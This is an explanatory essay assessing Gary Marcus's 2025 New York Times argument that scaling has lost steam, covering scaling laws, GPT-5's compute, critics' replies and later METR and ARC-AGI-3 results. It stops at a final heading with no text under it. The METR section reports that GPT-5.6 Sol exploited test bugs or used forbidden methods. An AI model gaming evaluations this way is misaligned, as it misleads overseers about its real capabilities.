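# Gary Marcus's 2025 New York Times essay on superintelligence and the limits of scaling

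## What did the essay claim, and what prompted it?

On 3 September 2025 the New York Times published a guest essay by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, *The Fever Dream of Imminent ‘Superintelligence’ Is Finally Breaking* (2025), which also ran under the title "How to Rethink A.I." Four weeks earlier OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had released its long-awaited model GPT-5, which disappointed many users. Marcus took the release as proof that the AI industry's main strategy, building ever bigger models, was no longer working as well as it had. He doubted it would ever produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant AI "as smart and as flexible as any human expert", and he urged governments and investors to support other lines of research.

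Marcus is a professor emeritus at New York University. He cofounded the machine-learning company Geometric Intelligence in 2014, which Uber bought two years later, according to a profile by Lichtenberg (2025), *‘It’s almost tragic’*. His doubts predate the current boom. In 2012 he wrote in the New Yorker that deep learning, the technique behind today's neural networks, was a ladder that would not reach the moon.

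### Scaling and scaling laws

The dispute is about large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn to predict what comes next in vast amounts of text and are then trained further for particular uses. Scaling means improving them with more data and more computing power ("compute"). The scaling hypothesis is the much bolder claim that enough scaling will lead to AGI, or even to superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in all areas. In a February 2025 Fortune article, *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus quoted one supporter of the hypothesis, Nando de Freitas, who wrote in May 2022, while a researcher at DeepMind, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!"

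Behind the hypothesis lay a measured regularity. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a model's loss, its error in predicting text, falls as a power law as model size, data and compute grow. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form, which one can write as

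$$L(C) = L_\infty + aC^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is the compute (or the model size, or the amount of data), $L_\infty$ is a floor that the loss approaches, $a$ is a constant and $\alpha$ sets the speed of the approach. For language models $\alpha$ is small. With an exponent of 0.05, say, a hundredfold increase in compute removes only about a fifth of the loss above the floor, and halving that loss takes about a million times the compute.

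Diminishing returns are part of the law, so it may still hold even if each new model costs far more than the last and improves less. The law also describes only prediction error, and no formula converts a given drop in that error into the ability to plan a project or to stop inventing facts. Kaplan and colleagues admitted in an appendix that they had no solid theoretical understanding of the laws they proposed, as the computer scientist Cal Newport noted in *What if A.I. Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, a New Yorker article of August 2025.

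### The 2022 essay and its reception

Marcus had attacked the hypothesis in March 2022, before ChatGPT existed, in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, an essay for the science magazine Nautilus. He argued that Kaplan's team had measured how well models predict words, which he considered different from comprehension. He also argued that the scaling laws "aren't universal laws like gravity" but observations that might stop holding, as Moore's law for computer chips arguably had. He thought the limits might already be near, and cited research from DeepMind and elsewhere in which models larger than GPT-3 began to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

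Marcus proposed, as an alternative, a hybrid of neural networks and symbol manipulation, the older style of AI that applies explicit rules to explicit symbols. One of his examples was a 2021 contest to build a program that plays the dungeon game NetHack, where a purely symbolic entry beat the best deep-learning entries by three to one. The game generates a new dungeon every time, so a player gains little from memorising old ones.

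The essay's claim rests on an argument Marcus has made since the 1990s, that neural networks do well near their training examples and badly far from them, a problem now called distribution shift. He described his original experiment to Leah Hoffmann in *‘Not on the Best Path’*, an interview for the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. In 1998 he trained small networks to return whatever number they received, using only even numbers in binary. The networks handled some new even numbers but failed systematically on odd ones. Every even number in binary ends in 0, so the networks had never had to produce a final 1, and they had not learned the general rule that a person would see at once.

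Leading figures in the field ridiculed the 2022 essay. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "Give me the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic", and Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, joked that cars with AI-powered driver assistance weren't hitting walls either. Marcus told Newport that the episode had in effect "excommunicated" him from machine learning. For a while events favoured his critics. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and was a great advance on GPT-3. *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* was Marcus's 2024 review of his own essay. In it he granted that scaling had "undeniably helped" but insisted that it had solved none of the problems he had listed.

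Optimism about scaling began to fade in late 2024, when The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's next big model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. Companies shifted effort from pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, to post-training, which refines the model afterwards. In a Fortune article in February 2025, Marcus wrote that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI despite about half a trillion dollars of investment. He pointed to Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, which had 15 times the compute of Grok 2 but still made elementary errors. He accepted that letting models compute for longer before answering would help with some problems, chiefly in mathematics and coding, where developers can generate plenty of verified data, but he doubted that it would help much in the open-ended real world.

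### The launch of GPT-5

GPT-5 was therefore a test case. OpenAI had historically used around 100 times more training compute for each whole-numbered GPT than for the one before, according to the research group Epoch AI in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). GPT-5 broke that pattern, but the public had come to expect a leap with each new number, and Altman encouraged that expectation. On a podcast in July, he said that the model had answered a question he could not understand himself and that he had "felt useless relative to the AI" (Business Today, *Sam Altman says AI might one day solve questions*, 2025). He also compared the model to the Manhattan Project (TechRadar, *OpenAI's CEO says he's scared of GPT-5*). Before the launch on 7 August, he told journalists that using it felt like talking to "a PhD-level expert in any topic" (Goldman, *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its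 most powerful AI yet*, 2025).

Marcus wrote in the Times that Altman had "implied" that GPT-5 could be tantamount to AGI. That is a defensible reading of the months of promotion, but at the launch Altman said that GPT-5 was not AGI, only "a significant step along the path" to it, as Albergotti (2025) reported in *OpenAI debuts GPT-5, calling it ‘major upgrade’ from previous models*. His reason was that the model could not keep learning once in use.

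Much of the anger that followed was about the product. GPT-5 was a family of models behind a "router", software that sends each question to a stronger or a weaker model. OpenAI made it the only choice in ChatGPT and withdrew the older models without notice, as the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recorded at the time. The router failed immediately, according to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*. Even when it worked, users who asked "GPT-5" a question sometimes got the best available AI and sometimes one of the worst, as the academic Ethan Mollick observed in a comment quoted by Willison (2025). Thousands of people signed a petition for the return of GPT-4o, an older model whose answers they preferred, and by 12 August Altman had restored it for all paying users. These problems don't show whether scaling works, because a company can botch the launch of a good model.

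Other complaints concerned the model's ability. Two early reviewers told Reuters (2025) that GPT-5 impressed them in coding, science and mathematics, but that the step up from GPT-4 was smaller than OpenAI's earlier ones. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* was more favourable, calling the model clearly superior to its predecessors in coding and creative writing. On 9 August, Marcus published *GPT-5: Overdue, overhyped and underwhelming*. He collected users' examples of the model breaking chess rules and mislabelling drawings, and noted that OpenAI's chance of having the best model at the end of August had dropped from 75% to 14% within an hour on the betting site Polymarket. He also conceded that GPT-5 was "not a terrible model" and had got several of his own test questions right.

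Three days later Newport's article appeared. Newport compared pre-training to building a car and post-training to souping it up, and suggested that the industry had turned to post-training because making models bigger no longer brought worthwhile gains. Lichtenberg lists other bad news from the same weeks: a widely shared MIT survey in which 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing, Altman's own talk of a bubble, and a $1 trillion fall in the value of the S&P 500. In *OpenAI's Waterloo?*, Marcus marvelled at how fast the press had come round to his view. The Times essay was his chance to make his case to a general audience while interest was high.

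### The six claims

One can divide the essay into six claims. Marcus did not number them, and the evidence he gave for them is uneven.

1. GPT-5 was a step forward but fell far short of what OpenAI had promised. Marcus wrote that within hours critics had caught it failing simple mathematics questions, miscounting and giving absurd answers to old riddles. It still "hallucinated", meaning that it stated falsehoods as fact, though he acknowledged that it did so less often than earlier models. Many users wanted the old model back.

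2. Scaling is an unproven hypothesis, and it has lost steam. Here he offered three cases. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, had 100 times as much training as Grok 2 and was "only moderately better". Meta's Llama 4 was much larger than its predecessor, and most people judged it a failure. GPT-5, he thought, settled the matter "decisively". That last case carries the most weight in the essay, and it works only if GPT-5 was in fact a scaled-up model.

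3. AGI is unlikely to arrive by 2027. Marcus gave this one sentence and no evidence of its own; it follows, if it does, from the disappointments just listed. He put no number on the odds. Nor did he think AGI impossible: he told Newport that new techniques might bring it as early as the 2030s.

4. LLMs do not fully understand what they learn from, and so they remain unreliable. The main example is chess, where models make illegal moves "no matter how many games they've been trained on". Marcus also reproduced two of his own posts mocking ChatGPT's attempts to teach him about cars. He allowed that LLMs are useful for coding, writing and brainstorming, with a human involved, but said that they had never been worthy of trust.

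5. Research should take its lead from the cognitive sciences. Marcus wanted systems built around world models, internal representations of the people and things in a situation and of how they work, like the mental file a reader keeps on each character in a novel. He wanted developers to build in basic concepts such as time, space and causality, since he and psychologists such as Elizabeth Spelke hold that humans are born with some core knowledge of this kind. And he wanted neurosymbolic AI, the hybrid he had promoted in 2022. For this he borrowed the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking, which LLMs resemble, and slow, deliberate reasoning, which they lack. He named Google DeepMind and Amazon among the companies already moving this way, and predicted that by the end of the decade neurosymbolic AI "may well eclipse pure scaling".

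6. The present strategy is economically unsound, and governments should regulate AI companies and fund alternatives. The Times essay is thin on the economics; it says little more than that GPT-5 was bad news for investors who had bet heavily. The arithmetic is in Marcus's interview with Lichtenberg. OpenAI had taken in $1 billion in July, and if it held about half the market, the whole sector was earning some $25 billion a year, while investors valued nearly 500 AI start-ups at $2.7 trillion. On regulation he wanted laws to address the costs that companies push onto the public, from deepfakes and cybercrime to copyright infringement and energy use.

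### Three propositions that are easy to confuse

Discussion of the essay, and of GPT-5 generally, tended to conflate three claims: that scaling alone will not reach AGI, that the returns to scaling are shrinking, and that AI progress is slowing. Any one of them can be true without the others. Scaling alone could fall short of AGI even if the scaling laws held indefinitely, because predicting text might be the wrong target. Returns to bigger training runs could shrink while AI improved rapidly by other means, such as better post-training. Progress could also slow because of a shortage of chips or money, even if the returns to scaling did not shrink.

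Marcus asserted that scaling alone will not reach AGI, which is his oldest claim and the one he cares about most. He also asserted that returns are shrinking, but did not say whether he meant the flattening that a power law predicts or a breakdown of the law itself. He wrote that scaling "worked for a while" and that luck ran out "over the last year", which dates the trouble to 2024 or 2025, much later than his 2022 essay had suggested.

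Marcus called GPT-5 a step forward and expected other approaches to do better. He did not claim that AI progress as a whole was slowing. In his post of 9 August, he had explained what he meant by hitting a wall: "Real progress on some dimensions, but stuck in place on others." Readers could still infer the broader claim from the headline about a breaking fever dream, and Newport came much closer to making it when he described a future of steady but gradual advances. *Notes and updates on GPT-5*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum that August, rightly noted that although GPT-5 was no great step up from GPT-4, it did not follow that progress had stalled.

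What would count as a refutation depends on which claim is being tested. A much better model would be strong evidence against a general slowdown, but it would be evidence against shrinking returns only if extra compute had caused the improvement. It would be little evidence against the claim about scaling *alone* if its developers had also used new training methods or symbolic tools, as nearly all developers now do. This makes Marcus's central claim hard to refute, but also less informative about how soon AGI might come.

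## Did GPT-5 show that scaling had lost steam?

Marcus argues that AI companies built much larger models, the models disappointed, and so making models larger no longer yields worthwhile improvements. Of the three models he named, he called GPT-5 decisive, but it probably wasn't a much larger model.

Shakeel Hashim, who edits the AI newsletter Transformer, made this objection on X soon after the essay appeared. He complained that Marcus never mentioned that GPT-5 "is not a scaled up model". Marcus called the complaint "intellectually dishonest". He replied that OpenAI had repeatedly implied that GPT-5 was scaled up, and that it was surely larger than GPT-4, the model he was comparing it with. If OpenAI really had decided against scaling, he added, that was "even more reason" to think the company knew that returns were diminishing. Hashim answered that GPT-5 was certainly not ten times the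 scale of GPT-4, and that there was a lot of evidence that it was smaller than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released in February 2025. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) reproduced the exchange in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*, a long reply to the essay, and sided with Hashim.

Marcus's earlier writing weakens his argument here. In his February article for Fortune, he said OpenAI had implicitly acknowledged that it would not get to GPT-5 purely by building massive clusters of chips and gathering more data.

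### How large was GPT-5?

OpenAI has not published the figure, so outsiders have to infer it. They know most about GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data indicating that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An H100 does roughly the work of three A100s, so GPT-4.5 had something like 5 to 20 times GPT-4's training compute. It was also expensive to run, and OpenAI charged outside developers 10 to 15 times as much for it as for GPT-4o. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* took that price as a sign of the model's size.

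GPT-5 was cheaper and much faster. In *GPT-5: a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford (2025) judged from how fast it answered that OpenAI had built it on a smaller model than GPT-4.5, probably GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. In September 2025 Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. The publication Transformer calculated that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations (FLOP) for pre-training alone if OpenAI had kept increasing compute a hundredfold with each generation. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4o is 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

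Marcus may still be right that GPT-5 was larger than GPT-4. But Epoch AI estimates that most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. If GPT-5 was typical of them, comparing it with GPT-4 is hardly a test of scaling.

GPT-4.5 would have been better evidence for Marcus's argument. It was a scaled-up model that Epoch thinks OpenAI probably meant to be GPT-5, and many people found it disappointing. Epoch's Josh You told Transformer he believes OpenAI found it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from its rival Anthropic, and that this was "a big disaster" for OpenAI. Lockwood called it a nail in the coffin for scaling laws. Wildeford was more forgiving, because GPT-4.5 had none of the training that lets a reasoning model work through a problem in many steps. But Claude 3.6 Sonnet was not a reasoning model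 either, so the lack of that training would not explain why GPT-4.5 was worse at coding.

### Why OpenAI chose a smaller run

Marcus's fallback argument was that a decision not to scale would prove him right. One commenter on his newsletter read this as the "exact point" of the essay. The essay doesn't make this argument, though it is stronger than the one Marcus made there. Whether it holds depends on why OpenAI kept GPT-5's training run small.

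According to Epoch AI, until 2024 developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September of that year, they found ways of training reasoning models that made extra post-training far more productive. Tripling post-training compute now helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute. Epoch's illustrative figures for a model like GPT-4.5 are $200 million for pre-training and $2 million for post-training. At those figures, tripling post-training would cost another $4 million, compared with another $400 million for tripling pre-training.

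Epoch's own illustration instead shows how much a company could save. With the new techniques, a company could spend the same $2 million on post-training but only $20 million on pre-training and get similar performance. That would cut the cost of the final run from $202 million to $22 million, or by about nine-tenths. Epoch warns that the tenfold saving in pre-training is a rough estimate from limited data and varies with the benchmark. The dollar figures are illustrative; elsewhere in the same analysis, Epoch guesses that GPT-4.5 cost somewhat less than $500 million.

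So a sensible company would have moved its money to post-training even if pre-training still worked as well as ever. OpenAI's choice shows that bigger pre-training runs had become a worse use of money than post-training, but not that they yielded less improvement for the same money than before, which is what "lost steam" suggests. Mowshowitz conceded the weaker point, that scaling up model size alone had lost steam "in relative terms", and added that this had been clear since OpenAI's first reasoning models.

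According to Epoch, OpenAI didn't give the new training to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because it was short of time. Post-training a large model takes many slow experiments and a lot of specially made data, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors, especially Anthropic. Chips were also scarce. In Transformer, You estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 of them at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have tied up about half for three months, when the company needed them to serve users and run experiments. Marcus had asked on X how a company valued at $300 billion could lack the money to scale, but OpenAI was spending more on compute than ever. Epoch puts its research and development compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025, and thinks GPT-5 probably cost more to develop than GPT-4.5, counting experiments.

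These explanations are plausible, but they come from outsiders, and they don't rule out Marcus's. Wildeford could not tell whether OpenAI had given up some ability for speed or had found that a base model as large as GPT-4.5 did not help. He wrote that the second possibility would strongly suggest that old-fashioned pre-training no longer gave sufficient returns.

Epoch AI expected the shift to be temporary. Post-training was cheap only because developers had done so little of it, and by one estimate they could increase it tenfold every four months. At that pace, a $2 million budget would reach $200 million in eight months. Epoch therefore forecast that OpenAI would return to bigger training runs with GPT-6, probably exceeding even GPT-4.5's, unless good data or training environments ran short first. The philosopher Toby Ord was more pessimistic in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025). He argued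 that reinforcement learning, the main kind of post-training for reasoning models, scales "surprisingly poorly", and that most of its benefit comes from letting models think for longer, which costs money every time someone uses them. With pre-training stalled too, he expected less progress from added compute than many people assumed. Ord makes part of Marcus's argument more carefully, and his version doesn't depend on how big GPT-5 was.

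### Grok 4 and Llama 4

The hundredfold figure for Grok 4 came from Elon Musk, who said at the launch that xAI had increased training tenfold from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and tenfold again to Grok 4 (Buntz, 2025, *xAI releases Grok 4, claiming Ph.D.-level smarts across all fields*). Marcus repeated the number accurately, but the two increases were of different kinds. The first was ordinary scaling, with a pre-training budget at least ten times Grok 2's, according to *Grok 3 Scales Up*. For Grok 4, xAI put its extra compute into reinforcement learning, spending ten times as much on it as it had for Grok 3, according to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*.

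The two steps probably don't multiply to a hundred. xAI described the reinforcement learning as being "at pretraining scale" in its launch announcement, *Grok 4* (2025). If that means reinforcement learning and pre-training used roughly equal amounts of compute, and if the pre-training was about the same as Grok 3's, then Grok 4's total was nearer 20 times Grok 2's than 100. Epoch AI complains that xAI's public statements are often vague. It estimated that training Grok 4 cost $490 million and took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would make it the largest training run known at the time.

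Marcus gave no measure for "only moderately better". xAI reported that Grok 4 scored 15.9% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, nearly double the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, though companies choose which results to advertise. But Transformer noted that Grok 4 was not markedly better than rival models trained with less compute, which is more awkward for believers in scale. It quoted Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University, who thought that xAI had "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result". On that view, Grok 4 shows that compute is a poor substitute for good methods.

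Llama 4 fits Marcus's argument best of the three. Its largest version, Behemoth, used more than three times GPT-4's training compute, and Epoch AI notes that it did not clearly outperform competitors' best models. But one disappointing model isn't enough to tell whether scaling or execution failed. A scaling law describes what happens when developers apply the same methods at different sizes. Testing it would require comparing Behemoth with a smaller model that Meta had trained in the same way. A comparison with competitors' models mixes the effect of size with the effect of everything else the companies did differently.

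### What a hundredfold increase should buy

Suppose, all the same, that Grok 4 really was a hundredfold scale-up and really was only moderately better. Would that mean scaling had stopped working? The scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues has an exponent of about 0.050 for compute that developers divide in the best way between model size and data. For 100 times the compute this gives

$$\frac{L(100C)}{L(C)} = 100^{-0.050} \approx 0.79$$

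so the error drops by about a fifth. For ten times the compute, the step from Grok 2 to Grok 3, it drops by about 11%. Ord, interviewed by 80,000 Hours, called this "a pretty bad scaling relationship". A moderate gain from a hundredfold increase is therefore what one should expect if the law is working. The formula also covers only the prediction of text, so it gives no forecast for compute that xAI spent on reinforcement learning.

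OpenAI also used about 100 times more compute for GPT-4 than for GPT-3. By the same formula, that again cuts the error by a fifth, yet that step astonished people. Evidently, the same reduction in error can impress people in one case and not in another.

Pre-training error is an average over every word the model has to predict, and most words are easy. On a page of company accounts that ends in a total, only the last few digits require the model to add. A model that has learned to add will score barely better on the whole page than one that hasn't, yet it is much more useful to an accountant. The average can also fall because the model has become better at imitating a house style, which may be of no use to anyone. Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* cites the researcher Sara Hooker, who found that scaling laws reliably predict only pre-training error and that the link to performance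 on actual tasks is "murky or inconsistent".

Marcus rightly objected in 2022 that predicting words is different from understanding them, but this makes his later argument harder to sustain. If nobody can tell how much ability a model gains from a given fall in prediction error, then a disappointing product is weak evidence about whether the scaling law still holds. The same uncertainty weakens the enthusiasts' case, since no scaling law predicted AGI at any particular amount of compute.

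### Was GPT-5 on trend?

Mowshowitz also disputed that GPT-5 was a disappointment, at least compared with GPT-4. Epoch AI had found dramatic benchmark gains both from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5. But OpenAI released few major updates between GPT-3 and GPT-4, while by the time of GPT-5 users had already had GPT-4o, the reasoning models o1 and o3, and strong models from Anthropic and Google, so they compared GPT-5 with these more recent models.

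The comparison has weaknesses, most of which Epoch points out. Epoch had to use different tests for each step because models had come close to full marks on most of the tests GPT-3 could attempt. It chose tests that people discussed at the time and that the older model did poorly on, which favours large gains. The best single measure is the length of task a model can complete, which the research group METR tracks. On that measure, GPT-4 improved 36-fold on GPT-3 and GPT-5 improved 25-fold on GPT-4. Wildeford, who had not published high expectations for GPT-5, found that its performance was roughly in line with past trends, although it trailed Claude Opus 4.1 on one coding test and Grok 4 on two reasoning tests. He thought its results ruled out the very rapid progress that some people had expected from reinforcement learning after the demonstration of o3 in December 2024.

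This is good evidence that AI in general was not slowing down, but Marcus had not claimed that it was. It is not evidence for scaling in his sense, which is making models bigger. If GPT-5 was on trend, and if OpenAI trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, then OpenAI got a normal generation's worth of improvement mostly from something other than a bigger training run. His critics tended to make both points without noticing that together they support a good part of what he said about scaling.

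### The choice of errors

The essay's opening list of GPT-5's mistakes annoyed even people who didn't otherwise admire the model. According to Wildeford, the mathematician Daniel Litt did not find GPT-5 noticeably better for his work. Litt agreed that AI models can be made to give poor answers to basic mathematics questions, but thought that reporting this in the Times was "likely to mislead readers about their math capabilities". Ethan Mollick said that one can point out AI's flaws without claiming that it can't count or do mathematics, which "just isn't true". He worried that people who underrate the models will make bad decisions about them.

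Mowshowitz objected that the "old riddles" GPT-5 failed were new versions, altered to look like the famous riddle but have a different answer. GPT-5 would answer the original correctly. He also thought that several of the examples came from the router's default choice of model, and that the slower "Thinking" and "Pro" versions would have been the fair test of OpenAI's best work.

An altered riddle is a reasonable test of whether a model responds to the actual wording or to a familiar pattern, which is close to the question Marcus has been asking about neural networks since 1998. It is nearly worthless as a guide to how often GPT-5 goes wrong in ordinary use, but a newspaper reader who learned that the model "couldn't count reliably" would have taken it as one. The errors are also weak evidence for or against scaling.

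### How soon is "imminent"?

The essay's one forecast about the timing of AGI was that its arrival "by 2027" now seemed remote, but Marcus did not specify whether he meant by the start or the end of that year. Mowshowitz assumed the start, which left 16 months, and accused Marcus of moving the goalposts, since the forecasters Marcus was gloating over had talked about AGI during 2027 or later. Vladimir Nesov, commenting under the post, asked three AI models what the phrase meant and got the same answer from each, the end of 2027, which left nearly 28 months.

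On either reading, Marcus and Mowshowitz were closer than their tone suggests. Mowshowitz thought one could rule out full AGI in 2026, and he would have bet heavily against it in 2027. Marcus was really contradicting people at Anthropic. Jack Clark, one of its founders, said on 31 August 2025 that he still thought powerful AI would be "buildable end of 2026", with many copies running in 2027.

Marcus did not believe that AGI was far away, either. He wrote on X that anyone who thought it imminent was wrong, and Wildeford asked about someone who expected it in 4 to 15 years. "8-15 and we might reach an agreement", Marcus replied. He thought four years "awfully unlikely" because researchers were not really addressing many of the core problems. His range runs from 2033 to 2040. Wildeford's median was 2033, and Mowshowitz's, which he held loosely, was 2031. Mowshowitz found it extraordinary that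 someone could hold such a view and write an essay from which few readers would guess it. He argued that if machines as capable as human experts may be a decade away, governments should be preparing now. This criticism is fair, though Marcus did call for regulation in the essay.

Thane Ruthenis, another commenter on Mowshowitz's reply, disagreed with the second half of its title. He called rapid progress "indisputable" but was surer than ever that LLMs would not scale to AGI. He had spent months using o3 for mathematical research and Claude Opus 4.1 for coding, and both had fallen short of his expectations for "actual understanding", the same quality that interests Marcus. He compared the industry with Cyc, a decades-long attempt to build AI by entering common-sense facts by hand, which took $200 million and 2,000 person-years. AI companies now pay experts to write problems and model answers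 for training, and Ruthenis thought this reflected the same hope that enough specific knowledge will turn into general intelligence. He thought the approach might imitate general intelligence well enough with unlimited compute, but not with the compute anyone is likely to have. Even so, he put the chance that LLMs scale to something transformative or catastrophic at about 20%.

Nesov disagreed. After the models' results at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, he doubted that anyone could rule out AGI from LLMs of roughly the current size. In his view, they clearly lacked the ability to keep learning after training, but some form of post-training might provide it without more scale. Researchers had only begun that year to treat this lack as an important obstacle, so he thought nobody knew how hard it would be to overcome.

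## What did later models show about scaling and the nearness of AGI?

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, eleven weeks after the essay. Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, wrote on X that the jump from Gemini 2.5 was as large as any the team had seen, and that there were "no walls in sight". He credited better pre-training and post-training, which counts against the view that pre-training had stopped producing gains. But pre-training can improve through cleaner data or a better design as well as a larger training run, and Vinyals did not say how much compute Google had used.

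Stronger models followed every few months. Anthropic had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview by April 2026, and OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, a year to the day after Marcus's essay. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. Marcus called GPT-6 Astra "pretty impressive" and accepted reports that it was a genuine advance.

### Longer tasks

METR's time horizon, the measure on which GPT-5 had improved 25-fold on GPT-4, also covers most of this period. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually takes the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

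$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $P$ is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, and $\beta$ sets how steeply that chance drops as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is $h$, the length at which the agent has an even chance. It measures the difficulty of the work, and says nothing about how long the agent takes, which is usually several times less than a person.

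GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's figures for some of its successors:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon in hours (95% interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
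| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

Setting $P$ to 0.8 in the same curve gives the 80% horizon, $t = h \cdot 4^{-1/\beta}$. For Mythos Preview, $\beta$ is about 0.8, so a user who wants it to succeed 80% of the time has to give it tasks less than a fifth as long as those it completes half the time.

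By then METR was running out of hard tasks. Only 5 of the 228 in its set took people 16 hours or more, and it warned that measurements above that length were unreliable. In June, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the tests, or used methods that the tasks forbade, more often than any other public model METR had tried with the same agent software. METR (2026) estimated the model's horizon at 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, but did not endorse any of the three figures.

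METR therefore added much longer tasks, and some more open-ended ones, for the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week would be more than 17 times GPT-5's figure, though the comparison is rough because of the new tasks.

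Even people who expected fast progress underestimated it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that she had predicted in January that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician Fithian (2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI, so a model can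 pass quickly through that range without becoming much more capable. GPT-5 was already past that range, so this can't explain later gains.

### Unfamiliar games and open problems

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, so it can compare models that have become too capable for particular tests. Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4. GPT-6 Astra reached 166 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). In November, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra shared the lead (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #195*).

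ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to Marcus's concerns. Players are given small, unfamiliar games without instructions and must discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. Humans can solve all of them. Memorising old games helps little, as was also true of NetHack, Marcus's example from 2022. Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

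GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the difference to the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. OpenAI had been arguing since July that ARC Prize's simple setup held its models back. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* was sceptical, and reported that OpenAI revised five other published figures after the launch.

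ARC Prize will publish both scores from now on. It thinks an AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, and Astra fell well short of that. Still, Astra's lower score was more than a hundred times GPT-5.5's, and the second harness hardly gives a model an unnatural advantage, since people remember their own reasoning between moves. With the second harness, Astra needed fewer moves than the median human on 96% of the levels. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected people to remain more efficient than machines.

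This is strong evidence against the view that LLMs can handle only situations close to their training examples. It isn't conclusive, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus called the robustness of Astra's ability "THE key question" and expected plenty of problems in open-ended work.

AI also solved mathematical problems whose answers could not have been in any training set. One was the Navier-Stokes problem, which asks whether smooth three-dimensional fluid flows always stay smooth under the standard equations. OpenAI wrote in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model had already helped solve long-open problems in mathematics and had scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics questions. In February 2025 Marcus had accepted that longer computation would help with mathematics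 and coding, but he gave no hint that he expected anything on this scale.

### How much of the gain came from scale?

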